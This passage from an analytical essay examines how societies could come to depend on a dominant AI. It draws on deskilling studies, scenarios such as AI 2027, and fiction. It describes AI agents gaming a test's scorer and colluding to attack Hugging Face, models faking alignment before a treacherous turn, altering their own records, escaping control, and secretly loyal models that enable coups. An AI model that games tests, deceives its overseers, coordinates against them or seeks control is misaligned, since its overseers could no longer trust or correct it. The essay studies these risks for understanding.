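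Bales assumes that power stays spread among many governments and companies, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI system has unlimited ambitions. The catastrophe he describes could therefore happen without a dominant or misaligned system. A dominant system would still raise the risk, since one failure could cause several of these harms at about the same time.

The model doesn't measure how likely any of this is. Bales deliberately considers only how things could go wrong, and sets aside possibilities such as AI helping cyber defenders more than attackers. He compares his approach to NASA studying how a space mission might fail. Such a study is a good reason to plan for a failure, but not to expect one.

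### Do people lose skills when AI helps them?

People who leave a task to AI may forget how to do it, and would then find it harder to take the task back. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls the extreme form of this problem "enfeeblement". The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI can point out possible growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel.

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. The study included only colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, 795 in the three months before the system arrived and 648 in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval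 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, each having performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. The higher share of men in the later group can't explain it, because men were more likely to have adenomas. Workload is a more plausible explanation. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre España (2025) that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the system arrived, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The study did not report how long they spent looking for growths, which would have helped to settle the question. Zhou adds that the later patients who had a colonoscopy without AI may not have been chosen at random.

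A newer Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted polyps of at least 5 mm instead of adenomas, so one can compare the changes in the two studies but not the levels.

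| Doctors | Detection before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | not part of the comparison | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. Afterwards, their rate was not significantly different from before they had it, once Pedersen and colleagues accounted for which doctor performed each colonoscopy. The unadjusted rate was higher, mainly because the three doctors who had found the fewest polyps at the start did few of the later colonoscopies. Neither group did measurably worse after having AI than before.

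The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a moderate loss of skill, since its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. AI also didn't improve their detection, so they may never have relied on it, which would make a loss of skill unlikely. Sánchez, whose review does not include the Norwegian trial, treats the Polish result as a signal from a single study that could have other causes. That still seems right. A few months of using AI might reduce a doctor's skill, but nobody has shown that it usually does.

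Both studies tested doctors who had learned to work without AI. It would be more worrying if a generation of doctors never learned to. A doctor whose skill has faded can practise to regain it, but if the older doctors have retired, there may be nobody left to teach the younger ones.

Lost skill also increases the supplier's leverage. If a hospital's own doctors have become worse at the job, losing access to the AI system would harm the hospital more, though the supplier did nothing to cause this.

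### One flaw in many systems

A society that can no longer do the work it has handed to AI systems is in most danger if those systems all fail together. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano called this a correlated automation failure. He expected it to start with a shock such as a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack. A few automated systems would face conditions unlike those in their training and behave badly. Their behaviour would make conditions stranger for other systems, which would then fail too. People might not be able to regain control.

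A small change in the chance of failure could decide whether such a chain dies out. Suppose each system that fails disturbs ten others, and each disturbed system has a 5% chance of failing. Each failure then causes an average of half a further failure, and the whole chain averages two failures, including the first. If a crisis raises the chance to 9%, the chain averages ten failures. Above 10%, each failure causes more than one other on average, and the chain can grow until few working systems are left. In a model monoculture, the chance would probably be higher, because conditions that make one copy fail tend to make the others fail too.

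Christiano also described a darker version, in which training produces systems that seek influence. Such a system would have good reason to behave well during training and as long as people could correct it. When a system that seemed aligned reveals other priorities, Grey and Segerie call it a "treacherous turn", a common term. A crisis that left people unable to shut the systems down would be an obvious time for such a turn.

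Copies of a misaligned model might be able to act together without communicating. A copy could predict what the others would do much better than an officer in a coup can predict what his colleagues will do, because the copies run on the same parameters and would probably respond to the same event in the same way. If every copy would stop obeying once people could no longer switch it off, the collapse of the power grid might serve as a signal to all of them.

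Identical copies of an AI system can have conflicting aims. If one copy is selling a house for its user and another is trying to buy it for someone else, they will bargain for different prices. Copies would have a reason to work together against people only if training had given them a preference about the world as a whole, or if their separate tasks happened to call for the same plan.

### The argument that misalignment would be fatal

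Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make a much stronger claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expect an AI far more capable than people to pursue strange aims of its own, use resources that people need to survive, and defeat any attempt to stop it. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, not by writing aims into it, and many different aims could lead to the same good performance in training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes, although humans later invented contraception.

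Dependence matters much less in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument than in Christiano's. A country that kept people in charge of every factory and ministry would be fairly safe from a chain of automation failures, but not from the system they describe. Their argument depends on the system's abilities exceeding everyone else's by enough to give it a decisive strategic advantage.

The comparison with evolution supports part of the argument, because it shows that a process can select for one thing and produce creatures that want another. Good behaviour in tests therefore does not prove that a model has the intended aims. But most parents love their children, which is roughly what evolution selected for, so the gap between the target and the result can be fairly small. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that even a small gap would be fatal if the system were powerful enough. No experiment on today's models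 can settle this, because none of them is that powerful.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI coordinated a multi-day attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor from the safety group Redwood Research to work at OpenAI for a total of six days.

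About 1,200 agents communicated without authorisation, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a shared board, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. The agents were being tested, and their main motive seems to have been to find out how the test's scoring program worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) adds that they spent days trying to make the program accept cheating.

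This incident is strong evidence that many agents can organise themselves for a purpose their developer did not intend, and harm an outside company in the process. Nobody had to give them a secret loyalty or order the attack. The incident also weakens the idea that agents with separate tasks have no reason to cooperate, since each agent seems to have been pursuing a good score, and that was enough reason for them to work together.

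The attack is not evidence that the agents wanted lasting power, because their aim was apparently narrow and they pursued it only for days. About 500 of the agents that communicated did not join, and at least one refused because it judged the activity malicious, so similar agents don't always act alike. The motive is also somewhat uncertain, because METR had to infer it from records of what the agents wrote, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed.

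One of the investigators, Ajeya Cotra, wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the incident was a major warning shot and might be the last one people get. Her first claim is easier to support than her second. OpenAI's agents left enough evidence for people to reconstruct much of what they had done. More capable agents might leave less, but we can't tell from the July attack how soon that will be.

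### Could voters keep control?

An obvious reply to the fear of gradual disempowerment is that voters can redistribute the gains from automation. In the earlier example, workers lose 30 units of wages while tax revenue rises from 30 to 90. The state could replace all the lost wages and still have 60 units to spend, twice as much as before. Automation on this scale would make a country rich enough to look after everyone, if its government chose to.

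Whether the government can afford to replace the lost wages also depends on who owns the AI. If half of the profits went to a foreign supplier that the government couldn't tax, government revenue would be 49.5 units. After replacing the wages, the government would have only 19.5 units left, less than it had before AI.

Payments also don't restore the leverage workers have lost. People who live on a state income can vote for the government that pays it, but they can't strike if it stops holding fair elections. Voters therefore have the best chance of protecting themselves while the economy still needs their work, by securing their share of the gains in laws that a later government would find hard to repeal. Norway's experience suggests this can work, at least where institutions are already strong.

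Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out resistance that would slow the process, as if societies would slide towards disaster without noticing. Jedlička expects people to form movements for and against AI, and countries with different political systems to respond differently. This is a fair criticism, since people who lose their jobs to a machine rarely see it as a neutral trend.

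But resistance could also be dangerous. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of advanced AI, possibly before the AI arrives. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and people who expect to lose all their influence might likewise turn to violence or to a leader who promises to seize the AI companies. That leader might then gain the kind of control that makes an AI-enabled coup possible.

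### Would slow adoption help?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades. A new model may appear every few weeks, but organisations have to redesign their work before they gain much from it, and they are especially cautious where mistakes can kill people. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners first had to rebuild them around electric motors. On this view, people will have time to notice problems and write rules.

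This is a strong objection to any account in which most of the economy is automated within a few years. It is a weaker objection to gradual disempowerment, which could take decades and still be hard to reverse. Organisations that are slow to adopt a system are also slow to replace it. The Pentagon needed 220 days to replace Claude after less than two years of use, and an agency that had spent 20 years building its work around one system would probably need much longer.

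Slow adoption protects against correlated automation failure while it lasts, because systems that nobody has automated can't be part of a chain of failures. It offers less protection against the system that Yudkowsky and Soares fear, which might do its damage from inside a laboratory. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, without any customer having to adopt them first.

### Could different models watch one another?

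A government might use one company's model to check another's for secret loyalties, and the same approach could also help guard against misalignment. There is no evidence so far that models from rival companies share a hidden aim, so there is no obvious reason to expect a monitor from a different developer to protect a misaligned system.

However, different models often make the same mistakes. Suppose two monitors from different companies each miss 10 out of 100 kinds of harmful action. If their errors were independent, both would miss only one kind. If their errors had a correlation of 0.56, the figure Hossain and colleagues found for frontier models acting as judges, both would miss about six. A misaligned system that found one of those six could use it repeatedly.

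Monitors also help only if somebody can act on the warning. If two models report that the system running a country's hospitals is misbehaving, officials still have to switch it off, and they will hesitate if the doctors can't manage without it. The decision is much easier if hospitals have kept their staff in practice at working without the system.

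## What do novels, films and forecasters' scenarios say about a dominant AI?

Writers imagined people who couldn't manage without a machine long before any hospital relied on AI. In the older stories, the machine usually ends up with the power, either because people have forgotten how to live without it or because it stops them from trying. More recently, forecasters have written scenarios, dated step-by-step stories of a possible future meant to inform forecasting or policy. In several of these, the AI obeys its makers, and power goes to whoever controls it, such as a committee or a chief executive. The best known, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), made predictions specific enough to check, and its authors later estimated that AI advanced in 2025 at about 65% of the pace they had predicted.

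### Comfort and forgotten skills

In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in underground rooms and press buttons for food, music, medical care and video calls. A Central Committee nominally rules the Machine that supplies all this, but it mostly announces changes that no one clearly chose. Engineers know their own sections well, but nobody alive understands the whole Machine.

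People stay because they believe the air on the surface would kill them, and expulsion there is the worst punishment they can imagine. The authorities later abolish the respirators that visitors to the surface used, and few people object, since they had no wish to go.

When the Machine begins to break down, the music develops faults and the bathwater smells. People complain to the committee that runs the Mending Apparatus, the part that repairs the rest, and learn that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair. They get used to each fault. Emerson would have called this cost reduction, because it makes the faults easier to bear but leaves people just as dependent. Eventually the Machine stops, and the people who live in it die. The survivors are outcasts who had learned to live on the surface.

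The people in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) become equally helpless, but against their will. Robots called humanoids arrive in a small town and offer to do everyone's work. They must serve and obey people and guard them from harm, but in practice they put protection first. The humanoids stop people from driving, using sharp tools or playing dangerous sports, and they treat persistent unhappiness with drugs or brain surgery.

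One control centre on another planet runs all the humanoids. Its inventor, Sledge, built it to resist tampering by anyone, himself included, because an earlier discovery of his had led to a devastating war. When he sees what the humanoids are doing, he can't change their instructions. He tries to destroy the centre from a distance and fails, and the humanoids operate on his brain so that he no longer wants to resist. His precaution was reasonable, since making a system tamper-proof protects it from thieves and would-be dictators, but it also prevents the system's owners from correcting a mistake.

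### Computers that govern

Isaac Asimov was more hopeful about machines. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four huge computers, the Machines, advise the four regions of a united world on what to produce, though nobody has to follow the advice. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, notices small failures that the Machines should have prevented, such as a delayed canal and a mercury mine with falling output. He suspects that members of an anti-Machine movement have been ignoring the advice on purpose.

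The robot psychologist Susan Calvin gives Byerley a different explanation. She says the Machines expect some disobedience and allow for it. They arranged the failures themselves, making each just large enough for an opponent to lose his influence. They must not harm humanity, and they have concluded that humanity would suffer without them, so they protect themselves first. The Machines decline to explain any of this, and Byerley cannot check whether Calvin is right.

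In this story, the Machines steer people without withholding anything. They keep giving advice and the economy thrives, so few people have a reason to look for another adviser. Having four Machines doesn't help Byerley, because all four follow the same rule and reach the same conclusion about their opponents. He finds the Machines' control horrible, but Calvin thinks it may be wonderful because they have ended war.

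In Asimov's story "Franchise" (1955), a computer called Multivac determines the result of the 2008 United States election. It selects one citizen, a shop clerk named Norman Muller, and asks him about matters such as the price of eggs. It then combines his answers with data it already has about the country to calculate who has won. No one else votes, and Muller never names a candidate, but he ends the day proud that the nation has exercised its right to vote.

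People accept the arrangement partly because few remember any other. Muller's elderly father-in-law can still describe an election in which everybody voted. Multivac leaves no ballots to recount, so anyone who secretly controlled it could presumably choose the government, though Asimov never suggests that anyone does.

### A computer that controls the missiles

In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), a film based on D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the United States gives a computer sole control of its nuclear missiles so that fear and anger cannot affect a decision to launch. The designers seal it inside a mountain with its own power supply, where no enemy can reach it. Colossus soon detects a similar Soviet computer, Guardian, and demands a connection to it. When the governments cut the connection, each computer launches a missile. The governments restore the connection too late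 to save a Soviet target, and the two computers begin to act as one.

The Americans and Soviets then secretly try to disarm the missiles during routine maintenance. Colossus finds out and detonates warheads in their silos. It announces that it will govern the world and promises an end to war, hunger and disease if people obey.

Forster's characters depend on their Machine largely out of habit, but the people in *Colossus* know how to live without a computer. They are trapped because they gave it control of the missiles before they knew what it would do with them, and because its defences against the Soviet Union work equally well against its designers. A rival system would normally give them an alternative, but the Soviet system, Guardian, makes their position worse by joining Colossus.

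### How forecasters write scenarios

A forecaster who wants readers to check a scenario later has to include at least the dates, while a novelist can leave out both dates and probabilities. Kokotajlo and colleagues, most of them at the AI Futures Project, a research group, wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, starting with the months up to mid-2025 and continuing until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again. For 2025 and 2026, they relied heavily on existing trends in computing power and test scores. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

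In a tabletop exercise, players take roles such as the US president, a company's chief executive or the Chinese leadership, and decide what to do as the story unfolds. Someone may also play the AI. The players can think of moves that a single author would miss, but they know it is a game, so they may take risks that a real president wouldn't.

A detailed scenario is more useful than a vague one, but less likely to come true. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that specific hypotheses are worth working out even when a particular one is unlikely. If a scenario leads to a dominant AI in 20 steps, and each step has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole sequence has only about a 1% chance. The overall chance of a dominant AI is higher, because many other sequences could also lead to one.

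Kokotajlo and colleagues warn that their story becomes much more speculative after 2026. They thought the progress they described for 2027 could plausibly happen up to about five times slower or faster. When they published, they considered 2027 the most likely year for superhuman AI, but their median dates were somewhat later.

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios developed through morphological analysis. In this method, writers list the main uncertainties, give each a few possible values, and look for combinations that make sense together. Five uncertainties with three values each would produce 243 combinations, so the writers have to choose among them. One uncertainty in *Advanced AI* is whether a single actor dominates AI or many share it.

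A ministry can use a set of five scenarios to test a policy without agreeing on which future is most likely. If a contract with a single AI supplier looks sensible in four of them and disastrous in the fifth, the ministry can ask what it would cost to keep a second supplier ready.

### The two endings of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* centers on OpenBrain, a fictional American developer three to nine months ahead of its competitors. OpenBrain uses each model to help build the next. By September 2027, it has 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person, and its human researchers can barely follow the work. They find signs that Agent-4 is misaligned, and the model is in fact planning to make its successor loyal to itself.

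By then, OpenBrain depends on Agent-4, which does most of the research and protects the company's computers from attack. The company could go back to the previous model, but its Chinese competitor, DeepCent, is only two months behind, and OpenBrain's leaders fear losing their lead. After someone leaks the evidence to the press, the US government puts officials into the company's management. The resulting Oversight Committee has to decide whether to slow down.

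In the first ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, an AI company keeps using Agent-4, a misaligned system. Agent-4 builds Agent-5 to share its aims, and Agent-5 is so helpful that officials let it into the government, the armed forces and the economy. It then makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, which is also misaligned. By 2030, robots can do the work that the AI once needed people for, and it kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Agent-5 gained its position without fighting for it, because officials gave it more responsibility each time it did well.

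In the second ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, a result that two changed votes would have reversed. Researchers cut the private connections between copies of Agent-4, question the copies separately and catch them in contradictory lies. They shut the model down and build safer ones whose reasoning people can read. To keep OpenBrain ahead of China, the president uses the Defense Production Act to make five American rivals sell it most of their computing power. OpenBrain's share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%.

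In this ending, the misaligned model is gone, but a committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials, including the president, controls America's most advanced AI. Some members think about taking over the world but hold back, partly because their allies or the AI might betray them. Members can also read all of each other's conversations with the AI, so nobody can secretly get its help with a plot. In the 2028 election, the committee gives both major parties equal access to AI, partly because some members believe in fairness and partly because somebody might otherwise go to the press.

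The weakness of these rules is that the people they restrain made them. When voters ask the vice-president who controls the AI, he describes a group of experts without giving details, and he then wins the presidency easily. A few years later, most people live comfortably, many on a basic income, and ask a superintelligent adviser on their phone about their life plans. *AI 2027* leaves open whether the committee hands its power to Congress or keeps it for good.

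Kokotajlo and colleagues don't recommend this ending, although they prefer the decision to slow down that it depicts. In an interview with Rodriguez for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Kokotajlo described a future governed by the values of "one to 10 minds" and asked who would get to decide those values.

### One person in control

*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025) describes how one person might take control of the AI before any committee forms. OpenBrain's chief executive has a version of the company's model that never refuses a request and keeps no record of his conversations. In August 2027, he orders it to train the company's other models to be secretly loyal to him. He needs a few employees to give him extra access, so he tells them he is investigating spies.

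When the government sets up its committee, the AI that the committee relies on already works for OpenBrain's chief executive. The AI talks other members out of plots of their own and helps persuade the government to merge the rival projects into OpenBrain. The rival chief executives demand an audit and get one, but by then their own models are too weak to expose OpenBrain's.

Later versions of the model advise almost every ambitious person in the country, but they help the chief executive and his allies more than his opponents. They also write much of the code that determines what people see on social media. The chief executive could probably stage a coup, but he doesn't need to. He becomes the power behind a weak president, and the public gradually gets used to it. The world is peaceful and rich, and he decides its future.

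Kastner assumes that developers can give AI the aims they want, that other people can't reliably check those aims, that one company has a commanding lead, and that its chief executive is hungry for power. If each assumption had a 50% chance of holding given the others, there would be about a 6% chance that all four hold. Kastner's colleagues estimate a 2% to 20% chance that some chief executive uses AI to become dictator, if AI itself doesn't take over.

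Kastner acknowledges that the first two assumptions are hard to combine. If nobody can check a model's aims, its developer can't easily tell whether the training worked. The chief executive can't be sure that his model is loyal to him either, and Kastner suggests, as Filan did, that this uncertainty might deter someone from trying.

In a short fictional example from Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, the US government merges advanced AI development into one project in 2030 and puts a scientist called Nathan Reeves in charge. He replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, then has them build a secret loyalty to him into every new model. No outside organisation has AI good enough to detect this loyalty, and the army acquires large amounts of equipment that runs on these models. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with another country, Reeves has combat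 robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

Kastner's chief executive and Reeves both benefit from mergers that officials approve on national security grounds. In each case, the merger removes competitors whose AI might have exposed the plot. Reeves also needs an automated army, but the chief executive does not have to use one because so many people trust him.

### An AI that makes people need it

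In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares tell the story of an AI called Sable, which escapes from the company that built it by copying itself to outside computers. At first it needs people to run the power stations and chip factories that keep it going, so it can't kill everyone straight away without endangering itself.

Sable makes people depend on it. It arranges the release of an engineered virus that causes cancer, and AI turns out to be the best source of treatments. Governments devote more and more chips to finding cures, and robots replace people who have died or become too ill to work. Once the robots can keep everything running, Sable no longer needs people. A much more capable version of it uses up the resources they need to live, and humanity dies out.

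In Emerson's terms, Sable begins as the weaker party. It reverses the relationship by creating a need that only AI can meet and reducing its own need for people. A government that suspected the truth could refuse the treatments, but only by letting patients die. Yudkowsky and Soares use the story to illustrate their argument and don't claim that events would follow this particular course.

### Scenarios from 2026

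At the start of 2026, several AI companies were nearly level at the frontier, so one clear leader no longer seemed the default assumption for a story. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), by Steven Veld, therefore has OpenBrain enter 2027 only one month ahead of two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs.

At first the competition is useful. When researchers suspect Agent-4, the president orders it and the Elaris model to test each other. The Elaris model correctly concludes that Agent-4 is misaligned. But Agent-4 has altered its own records and casts suspicion on the other model, so the human experts can't be sure which one to believe. The president tells OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down anyway, which is easier because the country has another good model to fall back on.

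In one scenario, an AI called Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, and from China it spreads to computers around the world. It then publishes its parameters on every site it can reach and offers its services to dozens of governments. It tells them that the United States plans to dominate the world and that they need Agent-4's help to keep up. Countries without a frontier model find this offer hardest to refuse. Their dependence protects Agent-4, since shutting it down in one country no longer stops it.

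Competition between the American companies doesn't last either. In less than a year, the country goes from three nearly equal developers to a single dominant one. NeuroMorph merges with Elaris in October 2027, and in November the president makes OpenBrain sell most of its computing power to Elaris because China seems to have moved ahead.

In July 2026, Kokotajlo and five co-authors released the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario describing what they think governments should do. They call it a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China slow AI development so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), several companies in several countries would improve their systems slowly under an agreement that governments could verify. The extra time is partly meant to prevent AI power from concentrating in a few countries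 and companies.

One critical post, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, calls the plan only half a deal. It praises the proposal to let outsiders understand how companies train AI, but objects that the plan has no real procedures for making decisions. This is a serious gap in a plan that is supposed to spread power. Two governments might both see every large data centre and still disagree about whether to allow the next model, and whoever settles the dispute would have a great deal of power over AI.

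A reader who commented on the announcement objected that the plan doesn't consider a US government takeover of the AI companies, which could leave power more concentrated than before. The government has legal powers that might allow a takeover, and many voters dislike the companies.

### How the predictions in *AI 2027* have turned out

Kokotajlo wrote an earlier, less careful scenario in August 2021. It correctly predicted sweeping American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million, but it got many other things wrong.

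AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the AI 2027 scenario with what happened in 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, did the grading. They estimated a pace for each numerical prediction, where 50% means that reality moved half as fast as the scenario, and put the overall pace at about 65%. They judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on pace.

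| Prediction | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its US rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65% figure averages some very different results. The best score on the coding test rose 2.5 percentage points from 72%, when the scenario had predicted a rise of 13, while revenue grew slightly faster than predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category because 7 of their 15 predictions concerned computing power. A simple average of all 15 would have given 75%.

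In *AI 2027*, AI takes over coding around the start of 2027, 21 months after the scenario came out, and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. At 65% of the predicted pace, AI would take over coding after about 32 months, in late 2027, and reach superintelligence in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, so they moved this period later, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

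In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised the estimated pace to between 70% and 90%, with 75% as their main figure (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The increase doesn't necessarily mean that progress had sped up, because they also removed some older predictions from the calculation, including those about test scores in mid-2025, when progress on coding was slower than they had expected.

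Most of the grades concern what AI can do, how much money it earns and how much computing power it uses. The scenario has done less well on politics. In it, the Chinese government starts to merge the country's AI research in mid-2026 and sends most new chips to one giant site. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead saw no sign of this, although the scenario was about right on how far Chinese models trailed American ones. Their biggest error was about how important the public considers AI, but they suspect they picked a poor survey to measure it.

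Scott Alexander, who also co-wrote the scenario, gives it more credit, writing in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that *AI 2027* predicted "something like the fight over Fable", the Anthropic model that the US government cut off in June 2026. This is generous, because the scenario matches those events only in part. The government does tighten its control over the leading developer, and allies discover that they have seen only outdated models. But this happens in 2027, after a leak about a misaligned model, and the government gains control by expanding a contract, not by restricting a product that customers already use.

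The most important error in *AI 2027* for the idea of a dominant system is the size of the lead. OpenBrain's lead of three to nine months lets it race ahead of its American rivals, and Kastner's story also assumes a lead of several months. The real gap is two months or less, so Veld's version is a better starting point. The size of the lead was not one of the numerical predictions, so this error did not affect the 65% figure. Nobody can yet grade the part of *AI 2027* in which a few people end up in control, because the Oversight Committee, the forced sale of computing power and the 2028 election all come in October 2027 or later.

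## How well do fiction and scenarios match the analytical work?

Novels, scenarios and analytical papers largely agree that people come to depend on an AI system because it does the work well, so they hand over more of it. They disagree about who ends up with the power and how far ahead the system has to be. The two real cases from 2026, the cut-off of Fable 5 and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, look more like the analytical papers than the novels, though neither is a close match.

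| | Who holds the power | How dependence arises | Lead over rivals | Can people undo it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older fiction | Usually the machine | Comfort, lost skills, or control of weapons | Usually total | Rarely | None, since the events are invented |
| Recent scenarios | A misaligned AI, a committee or one executive | Companies and officials give more work to whatever performs best | Usually one to nine months | Only before a turning point, often in 2027 | Trends and tabletop exercises, then the writers' judgement |
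| Coup analysis | A head of state, executive or official | AI replaces soldiers and officials | Large for a company, perhaps none for a head of state | Hardly, once the army is automated | Past coups and experiments with simple secret loyalties |
| Gradual-disempowerment analysis | Owners of AI and states, or nobody in particular | AI replaces workers, taxpayers and writers | None needed | Less and less as people lose leverage | Disputed parallels with oil states, and a few studies of skill |
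| Cases of 2026 | The US government and, to a lesser extent, Anthropic | Ordinary purchases, and only one model on classified networks | Weeks or months at most | Yes, after 18 days and 220 days | Court rulings, official letters and company statements |

### Who ends up with the power

Older fiction mostly gives the machine a will and no competitors. Colossus decides to rule the world, and the one computer that could oppose it joins it instead. Forster's Machine is an exception because it has no apparent aims. Much of this pattern comes from the needs of storytelling. A machine that makes demands gives the characters someone to argue with, and a rival product that worked equally well would end the plot because everyone could switch to it.

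Analytical writers more often describe people, rather than an AI, gaining power. Forethought worries about presidents and chief executives, and Kulveit and colleagues worry about institutions that no longer need their citizens. The main exception is Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect the AI itself to take power. In *AI 2027*, an AI takes power in one ending and people hold it in the other.

The 2026 cases depended on a contract clause, an export letter and several court rulings. The stories largely omit such things. For example, no one challenges Colossus in court. *AI 2027* does better, since its president uses the Defense Production Act, but no court decides the outcome. A scenario writer could reply that courts are too slow to matter once AI advances within months. The 2026 record is mixed. The Commerce Department lifted its export controls before any court had ruled on them, but Judge Lin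 suspended the measures against Anthropic the month after the government announced them.

The biggest mismatch is in why a system gains power. In most of the stories, it is far better than its rivals. The Pentagon, however, depended on Claude because no other frontier model was on its classified networks, whether or not Claude was better than ChatGPT. A security clearance can therefore create leverage without a technical lead. This leverage is also easier to escape, because a comparable model exists and the customer only has to get it approved and installed. Most of the stories are about power that nobody can undo, and two reversible cases can't show whether a much larger technical lead would create such power.

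### Where fiction came first

Forster described people who had lost basic skills to a machine in 1909, more than a century before anyone tested whether doctors detect fewer growths after working with AI. Asimov wrote about Machines that steer people for their own good in 1950, over 70 years before researchers measured how a slanted writing assistant changes opinions. In the film *WarGames* (1983), some missile officers fail to launch during a test, and the military gives their job to a computer that later nearly starts a nuclear war. Forethought's paper on coups centres on the same worry, that automation removes the people who might refuse an order.

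An idea can appear in fiction before researchers study it and still be wrong. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial, for example, found no loss of skill, contrary to what some stories depict. Writers have published thousands of stories about intelligent machines, so some were bound to resemble later events, and people remember those. A fair test of fiction's foresight would need a sample of stories chosen before the outcomes were known.

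### What a story can establish

A story can show that each event in a scenario could follow from the ones before it, which helps rebut a claim that the scenario could never happen. Anyone who thinks a second AI system always provides protection has to explain why two systems couldn't join forces, as they do in the film *Colossus*. But the film gives no reason to think that real systems would join forces.

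Writing a story also shows which assumptions the path depends on. Kastner's chief executive could take power only because the rival companies' models were too weak to expose him. A government that reads the story might therefore scrutinise proposed mergers of AI companies more closely. Writers can also change one assumption and see what else changes, although they decide what the change leads to. When Veld cut OpenBrain's lead to one month, a rival's model was good enough to recognise that Agent-4 was misaligned.

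### Fictional evidence

Yudkowsky warned against using stories as evidence in his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. When he brought up advanced AI, people usually responded first by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. They knew the films weren't true, but they would still object that building a very smart AI had led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if citing a real war.

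A novelist has to choose one course of events, while a forecaster should assign probabilities to several. As Yudkowsky points out, a character may be ignorant, but the author can't write that the hero carried a titanium sword with 30% probability and a crowbar with 20%. The need to entertain also biases which events the novelist chooses. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's observation that a film in which humanity suddenly died out wouldn't be much fun to watch, even if that were more likely than a war that human heroes win.

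Starting from a film also skips most of the work of forecasting. If there are 1,024 equally likely futures, narrowing them to one takes enough evidence to halve the list ten times. A person who begins by asking whether AI will keep people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has picked one future without any of that evidence, and the discussion then stays on capsules. Similarly, someone who expected AI to threaten democracy with a robot army might have paid little attention to a contract clause about "all lawful uses".

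Yudkowsky admits to making the mistake himself. He once defended a character in a Vernor Vinge novel by protesting that the man had lost most of his hardware, before remembering that the character was fictional. He and Soares present the story of Sable in their 2025 book as an illustration, which is consistent with the essay, but it carries the same risk. A reader who finds Sable's engineered virus far-fetched may reject the book's general argument, which doesn't depend on a virus.

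### Why a detailed story can seem likelier

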